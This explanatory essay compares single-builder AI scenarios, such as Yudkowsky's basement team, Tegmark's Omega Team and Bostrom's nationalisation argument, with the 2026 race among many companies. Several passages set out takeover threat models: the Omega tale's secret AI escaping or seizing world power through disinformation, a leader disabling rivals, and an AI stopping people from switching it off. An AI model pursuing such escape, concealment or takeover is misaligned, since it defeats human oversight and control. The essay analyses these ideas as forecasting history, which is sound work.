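# Who would build advanced AI: the single developer of early scenarios and the many-company race that followed

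## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

In many scenarios written before 2022, a single organisation builds advanced artificial intelligence. It might be a leading laboratory, a secret government project, or a small team that finds the missing idea. In late 2026, by contrast, several companies build AI of roughly similar ability, others follow some months behind, and Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download. To compare the scenarios with the present field, a reader needs to know what the terms mean, which parts of a scenario events can already confirm or contradict, and whether the author expected it to come true.

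### Scenarios and forecasts

In the broad sense that suits this literature, a scenario is a connected story or model of how AI development might unfold, whether or not its author gives it a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has used scenarios for decades, defines a scenario more narrowly in its *Annex I Glossary*, as a plausible description of the future that follows from consistent assumptions about the main driving forces. It warns that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Similarly, a forecasting textbook explains in OTexts' *4.5 Scenario forecasting* that a scenario may have a low probability, while other methods aim at the likely outcome.

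A forecast with a probability is easier to judge, at least in bulk, because readers can collect many such forecasts and check whether events given a 20 percent chance happen about one time in five. A single forecast that gives a 20 percent chance that one company will be a year ahead of the rest in 2030 is not refuted if that happens. Most scenarios come without a probability and with far more detail, and each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to be right. Suppose an author describes five aspects of the future field, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent.

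Scenario writers know that vaguer statements are right more often and give critics less to criticize. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, nevertheless follows AI development almost month by month to superhuman systems. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen.

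### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, but researchers disagree about the exact threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. One requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work, and another requires matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

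Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Lifland's group defines "far" numerically, requiring the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median human.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one would last years. Lifland's median estimate for the time from a fully automated programmer to superintelligence is two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

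An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. AI can help with its own development without producing one, as a simple version of the model Lifland described to AXRP shows. This version holds the supply of chips fixed and considers only software. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency makes the AI better at choosing experiments, which brings M tenfold gains in research effort. The next tenfold gain in efficiency needs β tenfold increases in accumulated research. If M is larger than β, effort grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and each gain arrives sooner than the one before. If M is smaller, AI still improves AI, but each gain takes longer. M depends on how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments, and Lifland said hardly anyone had publicly studied that.

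A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leading developer can do now. A six-month lead therefore means a small difference in ability when progress is slow and a large one when progress is fast.

An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds the most advanced AI and the power it gives, and multipolar if several do. Two related terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination. These terms concern power, and the number of companies building AI is a poor guide to it. One company out of ten might later pull away from the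 others. Conversely, as Grace pointed out, copies of one AI could together outdo the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people might control the copies.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) are available for anyone to download and run. Its developer may still keep the training data and methods private.

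### Five features of a developer landscape

A developer landscape is the overall pattern of how many organisations build the most capable AI, what kind they are, how far apart they stand and how much they share. "One lab wins" and "many labs race" are too coarse to test against it. Sarma and colleagues point to a scheme by Chessen and Chowdhury that treats centralised ownership and the speed of takeoff as separate dimensions of an AGI future. This comparison likewise uses five features that can be checked separately.

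The first thing to compare is the number of frontier developers, meaning organisations whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. The count depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still qualify. A cutoff of four months may give six frontier developers and a cutoff of one month only two, so a count means little unless the cutoff is stated.

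The first developer's lead over the next also needs to be measured with care, because outsiders mostly compare released products, while a developer may be testing an unreleased model that is considerably stronger. An old scenario can't be expected to match exactly, so the useful distinction is between a lead of weeks or months and a lead of several years.

The main types of organisation that might build advanced AI are companies, states, universities and small independent teams, and these can overlap. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, separates the people who work on a project from the people who control it, so a company's engineers could build a system that a government controls. A scenario centred on a state project may therefore be wrong about who employs the engineers but right about who controls the project.

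Secrecy can cover a project's existence, abilities or methods. A company that advertises its products but hides its training recipe is secretive only about its methods. Bostrom thought that very large projects might be easy to monitor, but that small ones designed to be secret from the outset would be hard to trace. If such a small project existed in 2026, a survey of known developers would miss it. The survey can therefore establish that the known frontier is commercial and public, but not that no hidden rival exists.

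The last feature is how fast methods spread. They spread through published papers, staff who change employers, theft, open-weight models and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Fast spread does not necessarily close every gap, because a follower may know how the leader's system works but lack the chips to build it.

The features need separate marks because a scenario can get some right and others wrong. Suppose a 2005 novel has a private software company build AGI in a locked basement, five years ahead of everyone else, and no outsider learns how. Suppose four private companies then actually build AGI within six months of one another, selling products as they go, while engineers who change jobs carry the methods between them.

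| Feature | Invented scenario | Invented outcome | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier developers | One | Four | No |
| Lead over the next developer | Five years | Under six months | No |
| Type of organisation | Private company | Private companies | Yes |
| Secrecy | Hidden project | Products on open sale | No |
| Spread of methods | None | Within months | No |

The novelist deserves credit for expecting a business rather than an army laboratory. The four misses in the table are hardly independent, though, because a single wrong belief about secrecy could have produced them all. If nobody outside the basement can learn the method, rivals have to rediscover it, which keeps their number down and the lead long. Counting each miss separately would exaggerate how badly the novelist had reasoned. It is more useful to ask which belief failed and which others depended on it.

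### Before takeoff and during it

Many single-builder scenarios contain two claims that are easily confused. The first is about the years before takeoff, for instance that a secret project will be far ahead of every company by the time AI approaches human ability. The second is that during takeoff, once AI can do AI research, the leading project will leave the rest behind. Today's field is direct evidence about the first claim, but it cannot refute the second, because an author may have expected a crowded field until takeoff, when one project would pull ahead.

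In late 2026, people who disagree about most other things in this area still place the decisive part of takeoff in the future. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a September warning from prominent AI researchers about a coming intelligence explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam took the sceptical side the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). By November, some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, as Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and saw a potential for AI to take over within six to twelve months. If Christiano is right, claims about takeoff will soon be tested.

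The boundary is blurry, however, because AI already does part of the work of building AI. In February 2026 OpenAI described one of its models as the first that had been "instrumental in creating itself", a remark that Sarma and colleagues quote. They put the threshold of concern much higher, at the automation of all or nearly all AI research and development. They also expect a new capability to exist inside the company that developed it before the company deploys it widely. Takeoff could therefore begin some time before outsiders know, and some of what looks like the period before takeoff might later turn out to be its first months.

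Calendar dates are an unreliable way to divide the claims. A Scenario that puts a single developer in 2045 is not wrong just because there are several in 2026, unless it also required that there be no competitors in the years before. Some scenarios did require this. If a handful of programmers reach AGI from nowhere, the story implies that no large company had anything comparable just beforehand. That implication can be checked now, even if the author never stated it.

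### Forecast, warning and illustration

What a miss means also depends on what the author was trying to do. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) describes a scheme by Börjeson and colleagues that divides scenarios into predictive (what will happen?), explorative (what can happen?) and normative (how can we reach a given goal?). For old writing about AI, the most useful distinction is between a forecast, which the author thinks likely; a warning, which describes a danger worth preventing whatever its odds; and an illustration, which makes an argument concrete.

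Criticising a warning or an illustration for not coming true is often a mistake. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) quotes the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who insisted that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing that one is probable, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI in the same way. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five AI scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, ranging from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff. The five cannot all happen, so the failure of any one of them does not discredit the set. A warning may also fail to come true partly because people heeded it.

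Forecasts deserve stricter treatment, but "most likely" can refer to the single likeliest outcome or the median one. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare Podcast that *AI 2027* was one of many possible futures, though the one that seemed most likely to his team. The companion essay *Introducing AI 2027* adds that his median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still the single likeliest year in his view, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, puts the two dates further apart, with loss of control in late 2027 in the likeliest single story and around 2030 or 2031 in the median one.

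A story made of the likeliest steps has fewer surprises than its own author expects the future to have. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include it, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 percent.

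Authors are also more confident in some parts of a scenario than in others. Lifland said that his team tried to get the most important points right and guessed at the rest. They gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals their fictional AI adopts. The story has a single leading company because that was how the field looked to them in early 2024, and by the time they noticed the race tightening, changing this would have required too much rewriting. Lifland added that their next scenario would be partly prescriptive, with the US government acting as they hoped it would. It would therefore be a mistake to score the government's conduct in that scenario as a prediction.

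Even scenarios that nobody meant as forecasts can mislead as a group. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, observes that a typical workshop produces only three to five narratives, so some futures never get explored. The same can happen across a literature. If most writers choose a single developer because it makes a clearer warning or a simpler story, each may have good reasons, but their readers may still not picture many companies building advanced AI at once.

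## Which scenarios pictured a single builder?

Writers who pictured a single builder of advanced AI disagreed about who it would be. Some imagined a few programmers with a new idea, others a hidden group inside a profitable company, and others a project that a government would seize once success looked near. These texts rarely mention large companies racing one another in public.

### A team in a basement

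The best-known image of a single builder comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In June 2011 he debated the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the event as a follow-up to their long exchange of blog posts. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky calls his scenario a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admits to having stolen. He asks the audience to picture a programming team much like the small groups then trying to build AGI. The team finds some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and works in its basement for a while. It then builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows.

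Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were missing, each about as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He admitted this was closer to intuition than evidence. He thought the hardware could be ordinary, and spoke of a first working prototype running on a two-gigahertz processor, roughly the speed of the laptop he was holding.

If ideas are the bottleneck, money and staff matter less, so Yudkowsky was not very worried about governments developing AI. As far as he could tell, nothing happened when they tried. He thought the work needed bright researchers with freedom to explore, while officials wanted a progress report within two years to justify the grant. He said this might change over the next few decades.

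He explicitly expected one project to cross the threshold, and the turning point to be somebody's prototype rather than a large industry slowly reaching a certain quality. He gave no figure for the lead, because he thought the first AI that really worked would already have a large advantage. He expected knowledge to flow mostly towards the leading team, which would read everyone else's papers. His own organisation, the Singularity Institute, planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that others would publish theirs.

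Yudkowsky attached no probability to any of this, but he repeatedly said what he expected, so it is fair to read the outline as a forecast. The basement is only an image. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the typical version, in which a small team uses very little computing power to take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, and the world is utterly unprepared. Byrnes still believes much of this, so his description is unlikely to be a caricature. If the winning system looks unimpressive until shortly before it takes off, rivals have little to copy and governments have little to react to, which matters for the comparison with 2026.

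### The institute that meant to build it

Yudkowsky's small team had some basis in reality. In 2000 he led the founding of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which at first hoped to build self-improving AI itself. Its original plan, however, called for a large group of people rather than a small team.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can repeatedly redesign itself. His target was 2010, preferably 2005, because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology weapons could destroy humanity. He thought a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding, so volunteers around the world would write the core software in the open, as they had with Linux. Businesses would adopt it because it made programming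 cheaper, and the resulting industry would improve it much faster than a private effort could. His institute would then fund the final seed-AI project, which might run on rented supercomputers. If American legislation made the open-source work too inconvenient, Yudkowsky was prepared to move it to Australia or, if necessary, China.

By April 2001 he had added a note that dropped most of this. The institute no longer intended to work in the open, an AI industry might be unnecessary, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He had wanted an industry because he expected the programming to be enormous, but he said a better understanding of the problem now suggested that a seed AI might take fewer resources. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

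The Singularity Institute asked the public for donations, and its existence was never secret. An early announcement, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, mentions that the Singularity Institute was starting to promote safe AI designs to other AI projects. It also had small, acknowledged competitors. LessWrong's *Seed AI* names two groups, OpenCog and Adaptive AI, that were pursuing the same goal.

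Goertzel (2015), one of those competitors, recalls in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name, that enthusiasts thought Yudkowsky might produce a breakthrough any day. Some told Goertzel that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make such an AI reliably friendly. Goertzel had the impression that Yudkowsky hoped to finish a safe AGI well before anyone else finished an unsafe one. This rival's memory of conversations many years earlier would be weak evidence by itself, but it fits the revised plan. Goertzel also read Yudkowsky as saying openly, and Bostrom as hinting, that it might be best for a small elite group to develop advanced AI in secret, which is a view about what ought to happen rather than a prediction.

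The ambition softened with time. In 2011 the Singularity Institute gave its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, without specifying who would create it. In a discussion from October 2013, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky still summed up the mission as "just go do it", but added that the work did not necessarily have to happen in MIRI's basement. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, suggested in the same discussion that Google might within 10 or 20 years build a visual system as good as the human one and sell access to it. Yudkowsky didn't object to the example, but he expected commercial AI to stay well below the human level of abstraction, and he doubted that it had a smooth path to superintelligence. He thought the technology giants would make useful products but that AGI would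 come from somewhere else, which helps explain why they are missing from his basement story.

*The Plan to Singularity* should be judged as a plan, not a forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it", so when 2010 passed without a seed AI, a project had missed its target. But the revised version rested on the belief that a private team with modest means could build a seed AI, and that belief can be judged like any other factual claim.

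### The Omega Team

Physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with the tale of the Omega Team, which builds advanced AI inside a company. The magazine *Nautilus* also published the tale, as "The Last Invention of Man."

The Omegas work for a company that makes its money from ordinary, single-purpose AI. Most of their colleagues think they are dreamers who are decades away from general AI, and the Omegas encourage this belief to hide that they are very close. Their chief executive chose them for idealism as well as talent, and has warned them that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal its code. They go ahead because they are convinced that someone less idealistic will otherwise build general AI first.

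Their system, Prometheus, has poor social skills but is exceptionally good at programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, after telling their families they are on a company retreat. By ten it has redesigned itself once. At two in the afternoon, the fifth version far exceeds their benchmarks, and by nightfall they have decided to use Prometheus to earn money.

The Omegas begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of job on offer, and it writes a program for each that does only that job. The Omegas run these programs on rented Amazon computers under thousands of invented names. Each dollar they spend on computing earns more than two. They reinvest the earnings, doubling their money every eight hours, until they make about $1 million a day and no longer need to ask the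 company's finance chief for anything. They hold their income at that level because earning more would attract attention.

The Omegas choose films over computer games, the seemingly obvious next step, because films are safer. A game needs full access to the player's machine, and a security specialist on the team warns that Prometheus could use one to escape. The Omegas launch a media company with no visible link to themselves and sell animated series at 49 cents an episode. The company takes in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

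The Omegas work hard to hide all this. Prometheus runs on computers with no internet connection. The media company claims to buy its series from independent producers in places such as Yakutsk, where few journalists will go to check, and it hires real screenwriters as decoys. When people start to suspect strong AI, the Omegas pay for a disinformation campaign. Shell companies own their new data centres, and the staff there believe they are running a commercial cloud service. Scientists in several cities receive Prometheus's research reports and think colleagues at another site wrote them. Within two years the Omegas have far better hardware than anyone else, and they keep it for Prometheus.

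The Omegas then use the money and inventions to gain political power. Their free news channels win the public's trust and later begin to steer public opinion. Voters elect candidates picked by Prometheus, and an alliance of companies the Omegas control gradually takes over the work of governments, until a single power runs the planet.

No rival AI developer plays any part in the plot. The takeover lasts more than two years, and nobody else builds anything comparable in that time, even though the Omegas' products have set off a worldwide technology boom. The story's only explanations for this long lead are secrecy and Prometheus's own speed.

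Tegmark presented the story as a deliberately vivid illustration, not as the likely future. At the end of the excerpt in Nautilus, he asks whether anything remotely like it could happen, and whether readers would want it to. *Life 3.0* also has a section on slow takeoff and multipolar scenarios. According to *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, Tegmark also insists that Prometheus would escape the Omegas' control sooner or later.

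Three years earlier, a reader in Grace's online discussion of Bostrom's book had imagined a similar builder and decided that it would fail. A hedge fund secretly develops an AI with superhuman skill at hacking, trading and reading business documents. Other traders notice at once, and an insider-trading investigation exposes the fund before the AI has learned to influence politicians or to stop people from switching it off. Tegmark's Omegas avoid this by capping their early income and making films instead of trading, but the objection still has some force, because a secret project that needs money has to deal with outsiders, any of whom might become curious.

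### A project that a government takes over

In its chapter on who might win, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) leaves open how large the successful project would be and does not settle on one scenario. AI might require a very large research programme or only a small group, and Bostrom does not exclude a lone hacker. A large project is more likely if the machine has many parts that people must adjust to one another and fill with knowledge entered by hand. If the machine instead depends on a few basic principles, one person might supply the last of them after decades of work by others. Open publication improves the odds for small projects because they can start from everyone else's results.

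Bostrom thought systems with many parts would need more people. By that reasoning, even some people at MIRI had grounds to expect a big project. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, guessed that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being a clumsy assembly of parts.

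Bostrom distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it, using the Manhattan Project as an example. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and building operators. The scientists and engineers who created the atomic bomb answered to the US military, which answered to the government, which ultimately answered to American voters.

Bostrom thought a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it believed was close to takeoff. A powerful state might also acquire a foreign project through espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, or destroy one it could not acquire. All of this would depend on officials noticing the project in time. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for such projects, but he expected them to start once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence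 might be near. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes Bostrom's passage on this at length.

An agency that only wanted to track the leading project could concentrate on the few projects with the most resources. Preventing all unauthorised work would be much harder, because AI research, in Bostrom's words, "requires only a personal computer". Most serious researchers leave traces such as papers, conference talks, forum posts and degrees, but a small secret team could pose as an ordinary software business. An inspector would have to study its code to discover its real purpose. Few people have the skill to do that, so an agency could examine only a small number of suspects.

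Officials might also miss the danger for more ordinary reasons. Some breakthroughs are hard to foresee, bureaucracies can be clumsy, and respectable scientists may avoid a subject associated with hype. Bostrom recalled how much persuasion it took to win support for the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even when the project had reached its full size. Bostrom concluded that intelligence agencies might miss an approaching takeoff, especially if the breakthrough came early.

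He also briefly considered an international project. It could win if its rivals had to stay small to avoid detection, but a country that hoped to succeed alone might refuse to join, or might join and use the shared insights in its own secret programme.

Carrigan finds Bostrom's expectations of governments politically naive, partly because Bostrom writes as though technology firms did not already have close ties to national security agencies. The complaint is reasonable, since a state that already works with firms can steer a project without seizing it. It applies less to Bostrom's point about small secret teams, which have no such ties.

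Bostrom's nationalisation claim is hard to judge because he predicted seizure only where the government itself believed that takeoff was close. Prominent researchers now warn publicly of a coming intelligence explosion and the leading developers are still companies, but those warnings do not establish what governments believe. Bostrom also expected several well-funded projects to exist, with a typical lead of a few months to a few years, according to Grace's summary of his historical examples. His chapter is best read as a set of conditional forecasts and a warning.

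The reader who had dismissed the hedge fund was more worried about a state building advanced AI first. This reader thought the greatest risk was a well-funded intelligence agency such as the US National Security Agency, whose AI could use the agency's hacking expertise to wreck every competing project, leaving the agency as the only builder.

The table lists the scenarios by date. The builder shares the core methods only in the earliest scenario, which is the one Yudkowsky abandoned.

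| Scenario | Builder | Rivals | Secrecy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source plan, 2000 | Volunteers and an industry, then one final project | Many firms using the same core software | Open core methods | Plan |
| Revised institute plan, by 2001 | Private research team | A few other small groups | Public project, private methods | Plan |
| Basement team, 2011 | Small team with new insights | Similar teams, left behind | Key insights kept private | Forecast without a probability |
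| State takeover, 2014 | Project of any size, then a government | Several large projects, perhaps hidden small ones | Possible from the outset | Conditional forecast and warning |
| Hedge fund, 2014 | Secret group in a financial firm | Other traders, then the whole world | Hidden, then exposed | Illustration of a failed attempt |
| Intelligence agency, 2014 | State agency | Present at first, then sabotaged | Secret agency project | Warning |
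| Omega Team, 2017 | Secret group inside a company | None in the story | Existence, abilities and methods all hidden | Illustration |

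## Why was a small lead expected to decide the outcome?

In Yudkowsky's basement scenario, other teams are working on the same problem, but none of them catches up once the first AI takes off. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the most careful argument for why a close race could end that way. The first project can win without being years ahead, as long as takeoff is short compared with its lead over the second.

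### The lead and the length of takeoff

If the nearest rival is four months behind and takeoff lasts three weeks, the first project finishes before the second begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two go through it almost side by side, and neither gets far enough ahead to dominate the other. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would almost certainly involve one project at a time, while one lasting years or decades could well involve several. He thought a takeoff of intermediate length could involve either one or several.

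A project that finishes before any other could have a decisive strategic advantage, and might use it to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single global decision-maker. A singleton could be a tyranny, a dominant AI, a democracy, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

A group with a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton, a single body in control of the world. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage. Some people, including Bertrand Russell, advocated launching or threatening a first strike, while others hoped to trade the monopoly for a strong world government, but neither idea led to a singleton. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form one.

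Readers in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether the advantage had been decisive. One thought that a few bombs, used without moral restraint, could have won control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities.

To gauge how long leads last, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles, and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. All of these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If AI projects are similarly spaced, the leading project would complete a fast takeoff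 before the next one began its own.

Six races between the same two countries are weak evidence for a general rule, and most of them required factories, launch sites or fissile material as well as knowledge. Ord (2022) describes the dramatic success of Soviet spying on the American and British atomic bomb programmes, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to catch up. Bostrom suggested that mathematical discoveries, which need no new factories, might be a closer comparison for AI. For example, British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

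Bostrom also doubted that lags could disappear entirely, because even a rival that closely watched the leader might need many months to switch to the leader's approach. One of Grace's readers objected that a spy who has the leader's code can simply run it. Another replied that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost.

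### What a lead is worth

If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead of a rival, the leader's AI is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival's.

| Capability doubles every | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Month | 4 times | 64 times |
| Two weeks | About 20 times | About 8,200 times |

A six-month lead is a modest advantage in the first row and an overwhelming one in the last, even though the follower has not slowed down or made a mistake.

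Bostrom expected doubling times to shrink because the AI would contribute more and more to its own improvement. He defined the rate of improvement as "optimization power," the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance," how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than the project and the rest of the world combined. From then on, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

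Bostrom's example was a system that doubles in ability every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, the next takes less than five, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times more capable. At exactly 18 months the formula gives infinity, so the model must fail before then, and Bostrom offered it only as an illustration.

If a follower has an identical system but is six months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.3 when it reaches the crossover. Seventeen months later the factor is about 8 and rising steeply, although the follower is still six months behind. Bostrom compared this to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap between them widens once the first starts down the other side.

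For this reason he thought that one project could win even if two were in takeoff at the same time. In his example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the second project is six months behind the first. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15, so the leader has three months to disable the follower before then.

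Two reserves, computing power and knowledge, might make the fast phase faster still. If the AI initially runs on a personal computer, Bostrom wrote, its owners could increase its computing power by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars. An AI that could read with a child's understanding but at a computer's speed might also master the Library of Congress within weeks. These reserves can speed up the takeoff only if they are largely unused when the AI reaches human level. Bostrom recognized that the computing reserve might already be in use, because the first human-level AI might come from a large project that ran on expensive supercomputers. He therefore thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one, but didn't rule out a slow one.

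The formula in the table gives both projects the same doubling time, treats capability as a single number, and ignores how large each project is compared with the rest of the world. Its most serious omission is copying. If the follower can copy any of the leader's improvements four weeks after the leader makes it, the lead is effectively four weeks, however long ago the leader started. With two-week doublings, the leader is then ahead by a factor of 4 instead of 8,200. A fast takeoff therefore produces a single winner only if improvements also spread slowly compared with the pace at which they arrive.

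Bostrom knew that followers usually benefit from imitating the leader, but he doubted that this would hold if they fell too far behind. Just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front, a project far behind the leader might no longer understand its advances or have the equipment to use them. The leader might also prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals. Human organisations struggle to keep secrets partly because employees leave or take bribes, and Bostrom pointed out that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would not have that problem.

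### Would improvements stay with their inventor?

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one developer's improvements would spread to others, both in their 2008 blog posts and in their 2011 debate. Both expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but Yudkowsky expected that growth inside one system, while Hanson expected it across an economy of AI developers and their customers.

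Yudkowsky's argument in *Recursive Self-Improvement* and the posts that followed began with a feedback loop. Human researchers improve technology while their brains stay the same, but a self-rewriting AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. He compared this to the difference between spending a bond's interest and reinvesting it. He thought such a loop would either fizzle out or explode, because smooth growth would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. Hanson replied that many factors in an economy already speed one another up, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. He counted only three sudden and lasting accelerations in the past few million years: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry.

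That dispute was about speed. Yudkowsky also argued that growth would be local, because AI systems would be too different to share what they learned. In 2008, nobody writing a new AI program could buy learned knowledge and plug it in. Two AIs that saw the same apple would each form their own concept of it, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". The designs he had come across at AGI conferences were so different that he could hardly imagine any two exchanging knowledge directly.

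Improvements to the code would face the same barrier. An AI could change its own program far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design, so it would keep its gains and build on them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a new general-purpose algorithm might be worth selling. But an AI able to understand and install one would already be able to do AI research, so this trade could begin only if many AIs reached that level before any of them took off.

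Hanson thought the variety was a sign that the field was young. New technologies usually appear in a wide range of forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge on a design that later seems obvious. After that, competitors work on small variations, and anyone who keeps to an odd standard is marginalized. The researchers at AGI conferences were visionaries, who take incompatible approaches. Commercial developers try much harder to be compatible, because a group that shares its improvements usually beats one developer starting from scratch.

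Yudkowsky also expected better algorithms to matter far more than better hardware. He guessed that a mind about as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996, though he called the estimate very rough. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, and he suspected that evolution had designed the brain badly around that limit. If the estimate was right, a small team could afford all the hardware it needed at the start, and a successful AI might then spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

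Hanson argued that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from stored knowledge and computing power, and only a little from clever design. He added that the advantages of silicon over brains, such as speed and editable code, would be available to every competing team, so they would not put any one team ahead.

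Both disagreements rested on a third, about how progress in AI happens. Yudkowsky pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are about a quarter the size of ours and similar in overall structure. He argued that if so small a difference let humans dominate the planet, a few deep insights might let a machine do so too. Hanson thought humans came to dominate because language let them build up and pass on a culture, which brings little benefit until it reaches a certain size. In his view, the accelerations in growth that came with humans, farming and industry were all due mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, and each spread its gains more equally than the one before.

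Hanson said research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements rather than a few large ones. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply its ability about a million times, but he thought even that was "nowhere near enough" for a small project to overtake the world.

Finally, Hanson thought developers would have reasons to share. Those who feared losing the race could buy stakes in one another or exchange certain kinds of information, and ordinary leaks and common standards would narrow the gaps further. He imagined a large community of developers with real customers, mostly using the same designs and relying on the same stock of knowledge. He thought the whole industry might grow very fast, but found it hard to see one project getting far ahead of the others.

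Yudkowsky replied that AIs growing together could still leave humanity behind. This is a serious objection to feeling safe in Hanson's world, but it doesn't support the idea of a single winner. On that question, he had described a scenario he thought possible but unlikely, and wrote that it would count against him "to some degree". In it, programmers who only partly understood what they were building would make a system that did many tasks well but could not redesign itself. They would improve it fairly smoothly to average human ability, perhaps using huge amounts of hardware.

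### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a contributor to the LessWrong forum reread the whole exchange, about 700 pages, and asked whose views better fit what had happened since. The contributor judged Hanson's slightly better, largely because of the arguments about sharing and hardware.

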